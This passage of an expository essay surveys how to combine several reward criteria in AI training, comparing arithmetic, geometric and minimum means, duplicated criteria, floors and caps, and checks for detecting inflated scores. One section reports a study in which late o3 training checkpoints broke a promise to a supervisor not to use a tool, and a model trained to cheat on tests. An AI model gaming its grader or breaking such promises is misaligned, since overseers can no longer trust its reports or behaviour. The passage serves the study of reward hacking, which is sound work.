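Whether Actual Balance holds depends on which mean describes the designer's real values. Suppose training ignores harmlessness and turns answer B, which scores 0.6 on every criterion, into one that scores (1, 1, 0). The arithmetic mean rises from 0.6 to 0.667, but the geometric mean falls from 0.6 to zero. If the true standard is the geometric mean or the minimum, Actual Balance holds whenever all scores start above zero, so leaving out a criterion is riskiest for designers who reject compensation.

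Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the objective during optimisation so that it always includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. They prove that this helps, at least locally, if the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. Neth replies that updating the objective this way requires measuring the attributes the designer left out because they were hard to measure.

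### The right criteria with the wrong trade-offs

An objective that includes every criterion can still go wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that rise with each attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The paper proves that, if the feasible outcomes are bounded, some objective of this kind leads a sufficiently strong optimiser to a true value of $\eta$ or less exactly when some point on the frontier has a true value that low.

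In the effort model, every way of spending all of $T$ is on the frontier, including the one that gives $(T, 0, 0)$. If the geometric mean is the true standard, that point is worth zero, and training on the arithmetic mean leads to it. The table shows how much of the best achievable true value each training rule achieves when all three scores are sound.

| True standard | Trained on arithmetic mean | Trained on geometric mean | Trained on minimum |
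|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100% | 58% | 43% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| Minimum | 0% | 58% | 100% |

The geometric mean has the best worst case. With three criteria that each take a fixed amount of effort per point, an agent maximising the geometric mean always achieves at least a third of the best possible value by any of these standards, however much the effort per point varies between criteria. Maximising the minimum has no such guarantee, because a criterion that takes far more effort per point than the others can use up nearly all the effort and leave the total close to zero. When a designer is unsure of the trade-offs, this seems a better argument for the geometric mean than most of the axiomatic ones, though the guarantee doesn't cover faulty scores.

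Cross and colleagues prove only that a disastrous objective exists and leave open how likely training is to produce one. In another of their models, an objective can agree closely with true value almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst outcome. They describe the spike they construct as unnatural.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable agents. They consider fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, optimising an arbitrary objective is far worse than behaving at random, and a safe objective would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Choosing among ten types of mean supplies less than four bits of that information. In their model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe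 and still produces something valuable.

### Duplicated criteria

Splitting a criterion into several scores gives it more influence under any mean that weights scores equally, but adding exact copies of a score never changes the minimum. In the running example, counting harmlessness twice changes the arithmetic means to 0.500 for A, 0.600 for B and 0.550 for C, which reverses their ranking. Counting helpfulness twice raises C's geometric mean to 0.629, above B's.

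In the effort model, one action may raise the scores of all copies of a criterion at once. Duplicating a criterion under the geometric mean then raises its share of effort from a third to a half. Under the arithmetic mean, adding copies of harmlessness changes nothing until there are four, when the agent becomes indifferent between harmlessness and helpfulness. With five, it spends all its effort on harmlessness. A rubric with many items that all reward thoroughness can therefore direct more effort to thoroughness than its authors intended.

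Adding copies of a criterion lowers the minimum on average if their errors are independent. If a judge is equally likely to score an answer 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, and the true score is 0.6, a single reading averages 0.6 but the lower of two readings averages 0.55. Each additional noisy check on a criterion makes that criterion more likely to determine the result.

The simplest remedy is to fix a weight for each criterion and divide it among the copies, though this requires recognising them as copies. GEOMA does something similar statistically by removing correlations. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, instead graph which measures cause which, then choose the cheapest set that covers the rest. A measure is covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.

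Replacing effects with their causes is also risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal makes the agent stay there indefinitely instead of pursuing the real goal.

Shi and Knox recommend using several different measures when an agent can game them, so that gaming all of them requires something close to the intended behaviour. But they combine the measures by a weighted sum, so an agent can raise its combined score by gaming only the easiest one. Their advice works better with the minimum or the geometric mean, because neglecting the other measures then keeps the combined score low.

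### Vetoes and caps

The geometric mean's veto is useful only when the low score is accurate. Suppose a software error makes the harmlessness checker return zero for every answer. Every answer's geometric mean and minimum are then zero, so the agent learns nothing about helpfulness or honesty either. Under the arithmetic mean, the ranking would still depend on the other two scores.

A positive floor on each score weakens the veto, so high scores can partly offset a zero. With a floor of 0.001, an answer that scores (1, 1, 0) has a geometric mean of 0.1. With a floor of 0.1, its mean is 0.464, which beats an answer that scores 0.4 on everything. Choosing the floor is therefore as much a decision about values as choosing $p$.

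A cap limits inflation by ignoring any part of a score above some level. If the cap in the effort model is $T/4$, an agent maximising the arithmetic mean raises helpfulness to the cap, then honesty, and spends the remaining quarter of its effort on harmlessness. If the helpfulness score is worthless, the agent now wastes 25% of its effort instead of all of it. Under the geometric mean, the waste falls from 33% to 25%, and under the minimum it stays at 14% because no score reaches the cap.

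A cap violates strict monotonicity, since the rule no longer distinguishes real improvements above it. Capping the scores in the running example at 0.7 makes the arithmetic means 0.500 for A, 0.600 for B and 0.583 for C, so B wins. The designer may want this result, but an honesty score of 0.9 now counts the same as 0.7. Lowering $p$ also reduces the reward for high scores, without ignoring them completely. A cap is the better choice when the designer knows roughly where a score stops tracking quality. It does not correct a faulty score that is too low.

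### Do trained models pursue the score?

The effort model assumes that the agent finds the points that take the least effort to gain. Training can produce this behaviour in an agent that has no concept of a grader, but an agent that does think about its grader could also find flaws in new situations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If each copy leans more than the other towards what the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is following the grader.

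They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the work only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's rate before the fine-tuning was already close to 87%, so the large effect came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty.

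The tendency to follow the grader on neutral coding style choices also grew during training, while preferences among the other authorities changed much less. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

The evidence on growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. The method also gave mixed results for one of the three models the researchers had trained to please a known party.

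These results make it more reasonable to assume that a trained model will look for easy points. They don't support any particular mean, because Højmark and colleagues did not vary how the rewards were combined. A model that does whatever its grader rewards might inflate the easiest score under a sum and work on the lowest one under a minimum, in both cases only to raise its reward. One could test this with the same method by telling one copy of the model that the grader adds the scores and another copy that the grader takes the lowest.

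### Checks for each kind of gaming

To detect an inflated score, a developer needs a second measure that training does not use. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the training reward and the trusted measure over a moving window. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards zero suggests that the model is inflating its reward. It can also fall harmlessly, when the answers become so alike that the remaining differences in their scores are mostly noise.

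The same work therefore also compares the size of the gains by subtracting the trusted measure's rescaled gain from the reward's gain. A growing gap indicates over-optimisation. The rescaling is based on the first tenth of training, so the check assumes that the agent has not started gaming the reward by then. Both diagnostics are more informative when applied to each criterion separately, because a sound score can hide an inflated one in the total.

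Where outcomes are either right or wrong, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the false-pass rate, which measures how often a judge passes work that failed. A rise in this rate during training suggests that the agent is learning to look successful.

Other problems show up when a developer recalculates the results from scores already on file.

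| Problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty low score | Count how often each criterion is the lowest, and have a second judge rescore those answers | One criterion is usually the lowest, and the second judge disagrees |
| Duplicated criteria | Merge similar criteria and rank the answers again | The winner changes |
| Accidental veto | Try floors of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | The winner depends on the floor |
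| Inflation up to a cap | Track the share of answers at the cap | The share rises but the trusted measure does not |
| Wrong trade-offs | Rank the final answers by several values of $p$ | Training improves the chosen mean and lowers the others |

A developer can also pad an answer with harmless but useless text and count how many scores rise. If several do, an agent can use the same padding to gain credit on several criteria.

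None of these checks can find a criterion that has no score. To find one, people have to compare whole answers from before and after training and say which they prefer. Neth's cautious strategy, which needs only this information, is to optimise the best available objective, stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse overall, and look for a better objective before continuing.
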